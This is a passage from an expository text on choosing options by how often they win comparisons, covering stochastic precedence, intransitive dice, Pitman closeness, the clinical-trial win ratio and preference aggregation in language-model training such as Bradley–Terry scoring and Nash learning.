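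A farmer whose regret is proportional to the shortfall would feel better after taking the pill but would still plant maize. A farmer who dreads large regrets might switch from wheat to maize after taking it. That farmer had planted wheat to avoid pain, which was worthwhile only if the pain was likely enough and bad enough to justify the smaller average harvest. The sealed envelopes worked rather like the pill, in that more people took the bonus when they had less regret to fear.

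The pill would not change the hunter's choice, because the bear would still be there. It also would not help the official keep the job, or help a farmer whose landlord will accept a shortfall of at most 12. A farmer who does not trust any probabilities for the weather might also stay with wheat for the guarantee. But a farmer who trusts the probabilities, answers to nobody and would still plant wheat after taking the pill is giving up part of the harvest to reduce a regret figure that nobody will feel or act on.

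## Choosing the option more likely to turn out better

Regret theory gives large differences extra weight. A farmer could instead ignore the size of the differences and ask only which crop is more likely to come out ahead. This rule prefers option *a* to option *b* when *a* has the higher win probability:

P(*u(a, s)* > *u(b, s)*) > P(*u(b, s)* > *u(a, s)*).

Psychologists call this the "most probable winner" rule, and statisticians call the relation between the two options *stochastic precedence*.

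In the crop table, the win probability rule picks millet. It would still do so if the utility of maize in a wet year rose from 30 to 3,000, because the rule depends only on which option is better in each state, not by how much. Minimax regret would switch from wheat to maize, because the largest regret from wheat would rise to 2,982. Under the win probability rule, the loss of expected utility can approach half of the largest difference between the two options in any state. Since that difference can be any size, the loss has no upper limit.

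*Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) gives an example with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One option pays 1,000 on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays 999 either way. The rule selects the first option because it pays 1 more whenever the coin lands heads, even though its average payoff is only 600.

The win probability rule gives rare disasters as little weight as rare windfalls. Someone who follows it buys neither insurance nor lottery tickets, whereas someone who follows regret theory may buy both, as described earlier. Insurance against a 1% chance of losing 100 leaves the buyer worse off 99 times in 100, even if it costs only a penny.

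*A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications* (Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme, 2026) points out that, when ties are impossible, having the higher win probability amounts to having a positive median difference. Expected utility depends on the mean difference, so the two rules agree in the common case where the differences are spread symmetrically, as in a normal distribution. Maize's differences from millet (30, −1 and −16) are lopsided, with a mean of 4.33 and a median of −1, so expected utility favours maize while the win-probability rule favours millet.

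The rule also needs less information, because a farmer can use it knowing only which crop did better each year, not by how much. But the farmer in the crop table also knows the size of the differences.

### Dice that beat one another in a circle

The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that show another problem with this rule. Martin Gardner made them famous in *Scientific American* in 1970. Poddiakov lists their faces in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*

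| Die | Faces | Average | How it beats the next die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 | Beats B by rolling a 4: 2/3 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Beats C when C rolls a 2: 2/3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 | Beats D by rolling a 6, or a 2 against a 1: 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Beats A by rolling a 5, or a 1 against a 0: 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 |

Whichever die an opponent picks, another die beats it two times in three. If the numbers on the faces are utilities, C has the highest expected utility of the four dice and A has the lowest, yet B beats C and A beats B. The X, Y, Z table used for regret theory also produces a cycle under this rule, but in the opposite direction.

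Average advantages add up, so they cannot form a cycle. If *a* is ahead of *b* on average and *b* is ahead of *c*, then *a* must be ahead of *c*. Probabilities of winning can form a cycle because two of its three wins (*a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*) can occur together in every state, so all three wins can each have a probability as high as two thirds.

Three options that do not share states have a slightly lower limit, which the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła studied in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate their paradox with three investment portfolios, whose returns are independent:

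- K returns $4 million with probability 2/3, and otherwise $1 million.
- L returns $3 million for certain.
- M returns $2 million with probability 2/3, and otherwise $5 million.

K beats L with probability 2/3, L beats M with probability 2/3, and M beats K with probability 5/9. If we replace 2/3 with *t*, the first two probabilities become *t*. M beats K if M returns $5 million, or if M returns $2 million and K returns $1 million, which has probability (1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *t*) = 1 − *t*². The smallest of the three probabilities is highest when they are all equal, so *t* = 1 − *t*², which gives *t* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. No cycle of three independent options can have a higher smallest probability.

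The statistician Colin Blyth published further paradoxes of this kind in 1972. In one type, the option that wins every two-way comparison is the least likely to be the best of the three. A University of Waterloo course note uses a diner who scores pies from 1 to 6. Suppose the scores are independent and have these chances:

| Pie | Scores | Average | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
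| Apple | 3 always | 3 | 29% |
| Blueberry | 2 (56%), 4 (22%), 6 (22%) | 3.32 | 33% |
| Cherry | 1 (51%), 5 (49%) | 2.96 | 38% |

"More likely to turn out better" is ambiguous when there are more than two options. Apple pie beats blueberry 56% of the time and cherry 51% of the time, so a diner who compares pies two at a time orders apple. A diner who wants the pie most likely to be the best of the three orders cherry, and one who wants the most enjoyment on average orders blueberry. If the phrase means "most likely to be the best", the choice also depends on which other options are available. In the crop table, millet is the best crop in two thirds of years, but adding sorghum, with utilities of 0, 22 and 0, would cut that to one third, the same as for maize and sorghum.

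### How the results are matched

An option's expected utility depends only on its own results and their chances, while its win probability also depends on which of the other option's results occur alongside them. De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013), in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence*, show that two options with the same chance of each result can have almost any win probability against each other.

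In a version of their construction with 100 equally likely states, the first option pays 1 in state 1, 2 in state 2, and so on up to 100. The second pays 1 more than the first in each of the first 99 states, and 1 in the last. Both options pay each amount from 1 to 100 with the same probability, yet the second has a 99% chance of paying more than the first.

Shifting the results again gives a third option that beats the second 99% of the time, and the hundredth shift gives back the first option. A trader who charges 0.5 per shift can offer 100 swaps, each of which leaves the chooser better off in 99 states out of 100. The chooser ends up with the original option but has paid 50, almost all of its average value of 50.5. As with regret theory, a chooser who foresaw the whole series could stop earlier.

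*Stochastic dominance* avoids this problem by ignoring which results occur in the same state. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of exceeding every level of utility, and a higher chance for some level. When the states are equally likely, we can check this by sorting each option's results and comparing worst with worst, middle with middle and best with best.

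| Crop | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Wheat | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Millet | 0 | 10 | 16 |

The win probability rule selects millet, but wheat stochastically dominates it. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers a better harvest would therefore choose wheat, however large or small the gaps between the harvests. Millet wins more often only because its good harvests come in years when wheat does slightly worse. If the two crops grew in separate regions with independent weather, wheat would beat millet with probability 5/9 and lose with probability 3/9. De Santis and colleagues note that an option that stochastically dominates another has at least an even chance of beating it when the two are independent, but not necessarily when they are dependent.

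Stochastic dominance can't replace the win probability rule altogether, because it leaves many pairs unranked. Maize's good years are better than wheat's but its bad years are worse, so neither dominates the other. According to *Conditional Precedence Orders*, comparing win probabilities ranks any two options and accounts for how their outcomes are matched, but the ranking may not be transitive. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) describes a higher win probability as too weak a condition to replace dominance.

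Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme propose a criterion that uses both how the options' outcomes are matched and how much they differ. Option *a* passes against option *b* if, for every margin *t*, *a* is at least as likely to win by more than *t* as to lose by more than *t*. They credit Montes and colleagues with a 2020 result that links the criterion to regret theory. An option that passes does at least as well as its rival under every increasing *f* in the pairwise formula given earlier, so counting wins, expected utility and regret theory cannot rank the two options in opposite orders.

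Maize passes against wheat because it wins by 12 and by 1 and loses only once, by 10. When millet is compared with maize or wheat, neither crop passes. The choice between maize and millet therefore does depend on how much the size of a difference should count.

### Pitman's closeness criterion

Statisticians have argued over the same question when choosing between *estimators*, the formulas that turn data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. In 1937 Edwin Pitman suggested preferring the estimator that is closer to the truth more often. The usual alternative is to prefer the one with the lower *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, which penalises large errors heavily.

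Yatracos (2011), in *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D*, compares the two criteria for estimating the variance of a normal distribution. The usual formulas add up the squared deviations from the sample mean and divide by a number close to the sample size *n*. Dividing by *n* + 1 gives the smallest mean squared error, about 7% smaller than dividing by *n* when there are five observations. But dividing by *n* gives the closer estimate in 76% of samples of five, and in 59% of samples of 50. The larger divisor lowers every estimate. This makes the estimate more accurate in the few samples where it is far too high, which dominate the mean squared error, but less accurate in most of the others.

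The statistician C. R. Rao revived interest in Pitman's criterion around 1980. Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993), in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion*, objected that it can rank estimators in a circle and that considering how two estimators vary together can mislead. They concluded that statisticians should use it "very cautiously, if ever". Yatracos reports that they also complained that the criterion may depend on what happens in barely more than half of the possible samples.

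Rao replied to the critics by changing the probabilities in one of their examples, so that one estimator was closer to the true value with probability 1 − 10⁻²³ while the other still had the smaller average loss. Rao wrote that the critics might recommend the second, but "a shrewd businessman may prefer" the first. In their rejoinder, the critics hoped that use of the criterion would "finally cease". According to Yatracos, they did not answer the point about the businessman.

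Rao's example works better as an objection to squared error than as a defence of counting wins. An average loss can outweigh odds of 10²³ to one only if the loss in the remaining case is astronomically large. A businessman can lose no more than the business, so with a realistic loss function, expected utility would also favour the first estimator. Rao made an exception for customers with "a definite loss function", and *Mean likelihood estimators* (2016) recommends mean squared error or another average loss when errors have an economic cost. Both sides can therefore accept that someone who knows their loss function should use it, but they disagree about what to do when nobody has specified one.

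Pitman's criterion has an advantage in that situation. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location–scale models*, explain that in many problems with one unknown, the winning estimator depends only on mild assumptions about the loss. Considering only estimators that respond consistently to a change of units or zero point avoids cycles in these problems. Liu and Zhou argue that with several unknowns, the cycles return even under this restriction. They recover a winner by restricting the comparison further, to estimators that multiply one chosen starting estimate by a common factor. The winner is the best of that family, but the result does not show how it compares with estimators outside it.

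### When winning is the prize

Butler and Pogrebna use the three portfolios to defend the rule. A fund manager promises a reward to the broker whose portfolio does best over the year, so a broker wants to win and does not care by how much. In a contest between two portfolios, the broker should choose K over L, L over M, and M over K. A broker who trusted transitivity would infer from the first two choices that K was better than M, choose K, and win with probability 4/9 instead of 5/9. John Pratt objected to such cyclic preferences in 1972, but Butler and Pogrebna agree with Blyth, and with later work by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, that they are reasonable.

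*The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) compares the cycle to the one that can arise when a majority of voters decides between candidates two at a time. It considers the philosophical and economic arguments against cyclical choice, including the money pump, and concludes that such choices can be justified. Poddiakov goes further, claiming that when the options themselves form a cycle, the money pump works against people who choose transitively. When one teacher had students bet real money on dice like Efron's, the students assumed that one die must be the best and searched for it in vain.

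These arguments show that the rule is right for the broker and the gambler. They do not show that either has cyclical preferences over what they value. The broker values the reward, and the chance of getting it depends on both portfolios:

| Broker's portfolio | Rival portfolio | Chance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| K | L | 2/3 |
| L | M | 2/3 |
| M | K | 5/9 |
| K | M | 4/9 |
| L | K | 1/3 |
| M | L | 1/3 |

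This list has no cycle. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, the expected utility of a choice is its chance of winning the reward, and the broker maximises it in every contest. A portfolio's worth depends on what it competes against, so it is a mistake to treat that worth as fixed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity condition does not require it to be fixed, because "K against L" and "K against M" are different lotteries over the reward. If all three portfolios compete at once, K is the single best choice, winning with probability 4/9, compared with 3/9 for M and 2/9 for L.

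The fund's clients, unlike the broker, get the returns. All three portfolios average $3 million, so the broker's choice costs clients nothing if they care only about the average. But if M's best return rose from $5 million to $500 million, every win probability would stay the same. A broker choosing between L and M would still choose L, and the clients would earn $165 million less on average than they would from M.

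### Do people choose this way?

Butler and Pogrebna tested whether lotteries modelled on the paradox would produce cycles in people's choices. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds. The students chose between every pair in each set twice, and ranked all three in between. Each student then played one choice, drawn at random, for real money. The set that produced the most cycles was this one:

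| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | £15, £15, £3 | £11 |
| Sure thing | £10, £10, £10 | £10 |
| Long shot | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

A separate draw settled each lottery, so the likely gain beats the sure thing with probability 2/3, the sure thing beats the long shot with probability 2/3, and the long shot beats the likely gain with probability 5/9.

About 59% of the students' choices in this set formed a cycle. The average was 26.5% across ten of the sets, and 6% in the eleventh, a comparison set based on earlier experiments. But cycles went against the win probability rule more often than with it, by a ratio of 19 to 7. In the set above, the majority went against the rule in all three comparisons, with 71.5% of choices favouring the sure thing over the likely gain, 64.5% the long shot over the sure thing, and 73% the likely gain over the long shot.

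Such majorities do not prove that any individual has cyclical preferences. The majorities could form a cycle even if every student ranked the lotteries consistently, for example if the students were split equally between three different rankings. People also make mistakes, so *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) used the repeated choices to estimate how often students answered by mistake and what pattern of preferences they had apart from those mistakes.

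Birnbaum found convincing evidence of real cycles in three of the 11 sets, all in the opposite direction to the one the rule predicts. An estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of students had such preferences in those sets, and the average across all 11 was 18%. The 51% estimate is less reliable than the other two because the statistical model fitted that set badly. In the set with the most cycles, 26 students gave the opposite cycle both times, and none gave the predicted cycle both times. Many students stopped choosing in a cycle after the task that required them to rank the lotteries.

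The rule predicts the same cycle in most of the sets, but evidence for that cycle was significant in only two, and in one of those the rule predicts no cycle. In the other, only seven students repeated the cycle. Birnbaum therefore rejected the rule as a description of how the students chose. This does not count against the broker's reasoning, because the students received the prize from the lottery they chose and gained nothing more if it beat the other lottery's prize.

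Regret theory can produce the opposite kind of cycle, but by Birnbaum's analysis, a regret-type rule does so in the set above only if people compare the prizes line by line, £15 with £10 and £3 with £10, as if the same draw settled both lotteries. The draws were separate, but the display may have encouraged this comparison by always showing the prizes in the same positions. Rearranging the lines would test the explanation, because if people do compare line by line, it should be possible to reverse the cycle.

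In a reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) accepted that the evidence for the regret-type cycles was the more convincing. Butler and Pogrebna had not predicted which direction the cycles would take. They had based the lotteries on the paradox, which favours the rule's cycle, but had also ordered the average prizes in a way that earlier experiments associated with the opposite cycle.

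## Counting comparisons across people: clinical trials and AI training

Choosing the option that wins most comparisons is a bad rule for a single chooser when a few large losses outweigh many small gains. The same can happen when the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose 100 people must all live under either policy X or policy Y. Compared with Y, X gives 60 of them 1 more unit of utility and the other 40 people 10 fewer. X wins 60% of the comparisons but lowers average utility by 3.4 units ((60 × 1 − 40 × 10)/100 = −3.4).

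This is the win probability rule with people in place of equally likely states. If people could transfer utility as they do money, each of the 40 could give up 1.6 to compensate the 60, and everyone would then be better off with Y than with X.

Averaging utilities across people instead of states requires the further assumption that a gain of 1 means the same for each person. The farmer's utilities did not have to share a scale with anyone else's. Someone who rejects all such comparisons between people cannot say that X is worse by 3.4, and may think that the best anyone can do is count how many people do better under each option. Health economists often adopt a common scale by convention, scoring everyone's health from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect health).

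### What a vote reveals about welfare

Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, works out how much we can learn about average utility from a vote. He assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, that everyone votes for the policy that is better for them, and that the government knows how well people do under the status quo. A proposal's utility for someone who votes for it then lies between their status quo utility and 1, and for someone who votes against it, between 0 and their status quo utility. Averaging these limits over all the voters gives a range for the proposal's average utility.

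To put the 60/40 example on this scale, let Y be the status quo and give everyone 0.5. X raises 60 people to 0.55 and drops 40 to 0, so its true average is 0.33. Someone who knows only the status quo and the vote can tell only that X's average is between 0.30 and 0.80. That range includes 0.5, so the vote is not enough to tell which policy is better. Manski shows that this is true of any vote that isn't unanimous, because the winners might gain almost nothing while the losers lose everything, or the winners might gain as much as possible while the losers lose almost nothing.

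Maximin therefore always keeps the status quo. Minimax regret compares the most that each choice could lose. Keeping Y could forgo up to 0.30, while adopting X could lose up to 0.20, so the rule adopts X, which in this case loses 0.17. In general, it adopts a proposal when the share of votes for it exceeds the average utility of the status quo. If people already had 0.7 each, 60% of the vote would not be enough, because the possible loss would be 0.28 and the possible gain only 0.18. If they had 0.3 each, 35% would be enough. Majority rule requires more than half the vote in both cases.

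Manski's threshold depends on the endpoints of the scale. If people had 0.7 each but no policy could push anyone below 0.5, the possible loss from the proposal would fall to 0.08 and 60% would be enough. A government using the rule must therefore know how badly a policy could turn out for the people who voted against it.

Others have been more hopeful about majorities. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1977 that people with little at stake often do not vote, which gives more influence to those who care. In the 60/40 example, Y would win if more than 20 of the 60 stayed at home. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato called it a "mild assumption" that the majority's choice has the higher average utility. This may often be true, but no one can confirm it from the votes alone.

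### The win ratio

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment affects deaths, hospital admissions and symptoms. The usual analysis records the time to whichever serious event comes first, so if a patient is admitted in March and dies in April, it counts only the admission. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, give the example of PARTNER, a trial of a heart valve procedure. This kind of analysis left out 61 of the trial's 144 deaths because those patients had already gone back into hospital.

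The statistician Stuart Pocock and colleagues published an alternative, the *win ratio*, in 2012. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in *The win ratio*, had outlined it the year before. It works as follows:

1. Pair every patient who received the treatment with every patient in the control group.
2. For each pair, consider only the period for which the trial followed both patients.
3. If either patient died in that period, the one who lived longer wins.
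4. If neither died, compare the next most serious outcome, such as the time to the first hospital admission, and continue down the list until one patient wins.
5. If the patients do not differ on any outcome, count the pair as a tie.
6. Divide the treated patients' wins by their losses.

Suppose a trial follows three treated patients and three controls for 12 months. The entries show how the treated patient fares in each pair.

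| | Control 1: died in month 9 | Control 2: admitted in month 5 | Control 3: no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated 1: died in month 10 | Win | Loss | Loss |
| Treated 2: admitted in month 8 | Win | Win | Loss |
| Treated 3: no event | Win | Win | Tie |

There are five wins and three losses, so the win ratio is 5/3, or 1.67.

*The SGLT2 inhibitor empagliflozin in patients hospitalized for acute heart failure* (Voors, Angermann and colleagues, 2022) reports the EMPULSE trial, which used this method for its main result. Half of its 530 patients received the drug empagliflozin and half a placebo, for up to 90 days. The researchers compared deaths first, then the number of heart failure events, then the time to the first event, and finally the change in a symptom score, where a difference of at least 5 points counted as a win. They paired patients only if both had newly diagnosed heart failure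 or both had long-standing heart failure that had worsened.

| Deciding outcome | Pairs the drug won | Pairs the drug lost |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 7.15% | 4.01% |
| Number of heart failure events | 10.59% | 7.65% |
| Time to first event | 0.24% | 0.57% |
| Symptom score | 35.91% | 27.48% |
| Total | 53.89% | 39.71% |

The remaining 6.4% of pairs tied. The win ratio was 1.36, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.68. Eleven patients died on the drug and 22 on the placebo, and the drug group also had fewer heart failure events and a larger average improvement in symptoms. Almost any way of weighing these outcomes would therefore favour the drug. However, the win ratio mostly reflects symptoms, because the symptom score decided 63% of all pairs.

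### Large and small wins

The win ratio doesn't measure how much better the winner did. In the small example, treated patient 1 outlived control patient 1 by a month. If the control patient had died in month 1 instead of month 9, the ratio would still be 1.67.

The method compares deaths first, but it counts a win on deaths no more than a win on symptoms. Suppose a drug raises the death rate from 1% to 3%, and in 60% of the pairs where both patients survive, the treated patient has slightly milder symptoms. The win ratio is about 1.42, higher than in EMPULSE, even though the drug triples the number of deaths. Nobody would approve the drug on that figure alone, because the trial would also report the deaths, but the increase in deaths can't be seen from the ratio itself.

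TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a leaking heart valve, is a milder case. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) uses it as one of its examples against the method. The treated patients were slightly ahead on deaths and valve surgery, with 2,884 wins and 2,644 losses, but behind on hospital admissions, with 1,948 wins and 2,871 losses. Those two outcomes alone would give a win ratio of 0.88, although chance could explain a ratio that far below 1. Adding a quality-of-life questionnaire, with 6,516 wins and 2,128 losses, raised the trial's overall ratio to 1.48. The patients who filled it in knew whether they had received the device.

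Researchers could instead give each outcome a weight, but Pocock and colleagues argue that the weights are hard to agree on and that the calculations become complicated. A ranking is easier to agree on, and *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* (2025) supports methods that at least make the relative importance of the outcomes explicit. But the win ratio still weights the outcomes implicitly, by how many pairs each one decides. That number reflects how common an outcome is rather than how much it matters to patients.

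The ranking can be contentious too. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* (2026) reanalyses TENSION, a trial in patients with severe strokes. Its main ranking put longer survival above recovery of function, although many survivors needed constant care and some patients and families might not want a longer life in that state. Other rankings can give different results. In *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint* (2026), ten physicians set the ranking. That may be a sensible way to reach agreement, but patients might rank the outcomes differently.

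### Follow-up, ties and cycles

The result also depends on when the trial stops. If the small trial had ended after six months, the only event would have been control patient 2's admission, and the treated patients would have had three wins, no losses and six ties. Halfway through the tenth month, the count would have been six wins to one loss, and by month 12 it was five to three. Treated patient 1 was ahead of control patient 2 until dying in month 10, which turned that win into a loss. A ratio for one length of follow-up may therefore not hold for another, and it does not show whether a benefit came early or late.

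Short trials and rare events also produce many ties, which the win ratio leaves out. In TRILUMINATE, 38% of pairs tied. Ajufo and colleagues prefer the *win odds*, which count each tie as half a win and half a loss and reduce that trial's figure from 1.48 to 1.28. Pocock and colleagues think the win odds add little insight and recommend reporting the *win difference*, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, alongside the win ratio. The difference was 26.8 percentage points in PARTNER but 1.9 in EMPEROR-Preserved, where most patients in both groups had no serious event. Both measures account for ties but still ignore the size of the gains.

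Win ratios can form cycles, as the dice did, and this matters more in medicine than it might seem. Once a standard treatment exists, researchers usually cannot ethically give patients a placebo instead, so they test a new drug only against the standard. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, show that the new drug could beat the standard, and the standard could have beaten the placebo, while the new drug would lose to the placebo. Reading the numbers in one of their examples as years of survival gives this table:

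| Treatment | Years of survival | Average | Wins against the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 2 (60%) or 5 (40%) | 3.2 | 58% |
| Standard | 1 (30%) or 4 (70%) | 3.1 | 70% |
| Placebo | 3 | 3.0 | 60%, against the new drug |

The averages give a clear ranking of the three. A larger trial would not remove the cycle, because the cycle comes from the true survival chances, not sampling error.

Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes also give a test that can rule out a cycle. It multiplies the new drug's probability of beating the standard by the standard's probability of beating the placebo. If the product is at least one half, the new drug cannot lose to the placebo more often than it wins. They apply the test to trials comparing the blood thinner dabigatran with warfarin and an older trial comparing warfarin with the care available in the 1980s. The product for all patients is about 0.43, so the test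 is inconclusive. For women it is about 0.55, which rules out a cycle.

The result for women is less secure than it looks, because the product falls to about 0.38 at the lower ends of the two confidence intervals. The win ratios for women were also converted from other statistics by assuming that each treatment changes the risk by a constant proportion throughout. If that assumption holds for every comparison, no cycle is possible and the test is unnecessary. The paper constructs its examples of cycles and reports none among real treatments. It also proves that some common outcome distributions, including the normal, cannot produce cycles.

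### One patient's chance of benefit

PARTNER's win ratio for deaths and readmissions was 1.87, which means that the treated patient won 65% of the pairs that did not tie. Each pair compares two different people, and a trial never shows how the same patient would do both with and without the treatment, so the 65% is not a patient's chance of being helped by the procedure.

The two chances can differ greatly. Suppose three equally common kinds of patient would live for 1, 2 and 3 years without a drug, and for 1.5, 2.5 and 0 years with it. The drug helps two patients in three. But in a trial that pairs treated patients with untreated ones at random, the treated patient wins only three of the nine possible pairs and loses the other six, so the win ratio is 0.5.

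Average survival does not have this problem. It falls by 0.67 years, from 2 to 1.33, which matches the average of the patients' individual changes (+0.5, +0.5 and −3).

Ajufo and colleagues raise the related worry that a pair might consist of a 40-year-old woman and a 70-year-old man. Matching patients by risk, as Wang and colleagues first proposed, makes the pairs more alike. Randomisation also balances the two groups overall, so the older patients do not all end up in one group. These replies support the win ratio as a fair comparison between groups, but it still does not measure a patient's chance of benefit, because even two patients with the same risk profile can respond differently.

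### Training language models on people's choices

Developers of language models also combine comparisons from many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers then fit a score *r* to the answers so that the predicted chance of someone choosing answer *a* over answer *b* is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r(a)* − *r(b)*))).

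This formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to win. The developers then adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. They usually limit how far its behaviour can move from the original, partly because the score is imperfect and pushing it too high can make the answers worse.

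A single score makes sense if everyone wants the same thing and sometimes makes mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, the score ranks answers by their *Borda count*, provided every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The score gives this ranking because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

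Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

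The Borda count also breaks menu independence. Suppose we add to the earlier example an answer Z that everyone likes less than Y. The 60 people who prefer X to Y rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the 40 who prefer Y to X rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

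Adding Z moves the highest score from X to Y, the answer with the higher average utility. But adding a slightly worse copy of X instead would have raised X's count to 80% and left Y's at 40%. The result therefore depends on which other answers the developers chose to include. Borda counts also reward dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Here, if the 60 pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 40% and X would win again.

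The score ranks answers by average utility in some cases, such as when people's utilities scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, and the scatter has no unusual shape. The Pell Grant information does not meet this condition, because a few people care about it far more than the rest. No way of processing the comparisons can fix this in general. If the 40 lost only 0.1 each from X instead of 10, X would raise average utility by 0.56, but people who always chose their preferred answer would make exactly the same choices.

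Giving less weight to extreme utilities is not always a fault, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. They suggest estimating a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score, which at least shows where people disagree. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. Ordinary scores ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

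### How much average utility training can lose

Real choices are not perfectly reliable, and this helps. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with β times the utility gap in place of the score gap. A higher β means more reliable choices. At β = 4.6, someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time.

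If we divide the gaps in the 60/40 example by 10, the 60 prefer X by 0.1 and the 40 prefer Y by 1. At β = 4.6, each of the 60 picks X only 61% of the time, because they hardly care, while each of the 40 picks Y 99% of the time. X then wins 37% of comparisons, so choosing the answer with more wins selects Y, the better answer. As β grows, the 60 choose more consistently and X's share rises back towards 60%.

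So hesitation contains information about how strongly people feel, provided everyone has the same β. This shared β takes the place of the common scale in Manski's analysis. If β varied, someone who answered carelessly would look the same as someone who barely minded which answer won.

Even with a common β, some of the information is lost. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case for that method. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

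D = (β/2) · (1 + *e*^(−β)) / (1 − *e*^(−β)),

however many people take part. At β = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is 43% of the achievable average.

A small group with strong preferences shows why. Suppose 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At β = 4.6, every comparison splits almost exactly evenly. The special answer is worth 0.19 on average and each of the others only 0.08, but the data don't distinguish it from the others, so with a long list of answers a method could find it only by luck. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap in value grows, so a preference ten times as strong has much less than ten times the effect on choices.

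Ordinary training on a learned score can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that if training can move the language model any distance from its original behaviour, the distortion is at most D², about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β it is at least roughly β, about twice the limit.

Requiring the model to stay close to its original behaviour can make things much worse. Suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C wins almost every comparison, but B beats it about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A only 2.2 times, because the few users who value B nearly always choose it. If almost all the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher score than A. If the original model hardly ever gives answer C, and the requirement prevents it from changing enough to start, training then favours B over A, even though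 B is worth 0.0002 on average and A is worth 0.1.

In that example, people judge an answer that the model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when answers appear in the comparisons as often as the original model gives them, which would be a fairer test of current practice. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits the same kind of score to users' choices. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one below it, and the ranking can depend heavily on which models the site compares.

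### Nash learning

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time, instead of giving each answer a score. The method gives a single answer if that answer beats all the others, and randomises among the answers if they beat one another in a cycle. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a mix and try to win the comparison.

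Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has distortion D, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, and that the requirement to stay close to the original model does not change this. The proof is short. Let U be average utility, and let ℓ be the average slope of the Bradley–Terry curve between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, divided by β (about 0.107 when β = 4.6). The chance that one mix beats another exceeds one half by at most

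β · [U(first)/4 − ℓ · U(second)].

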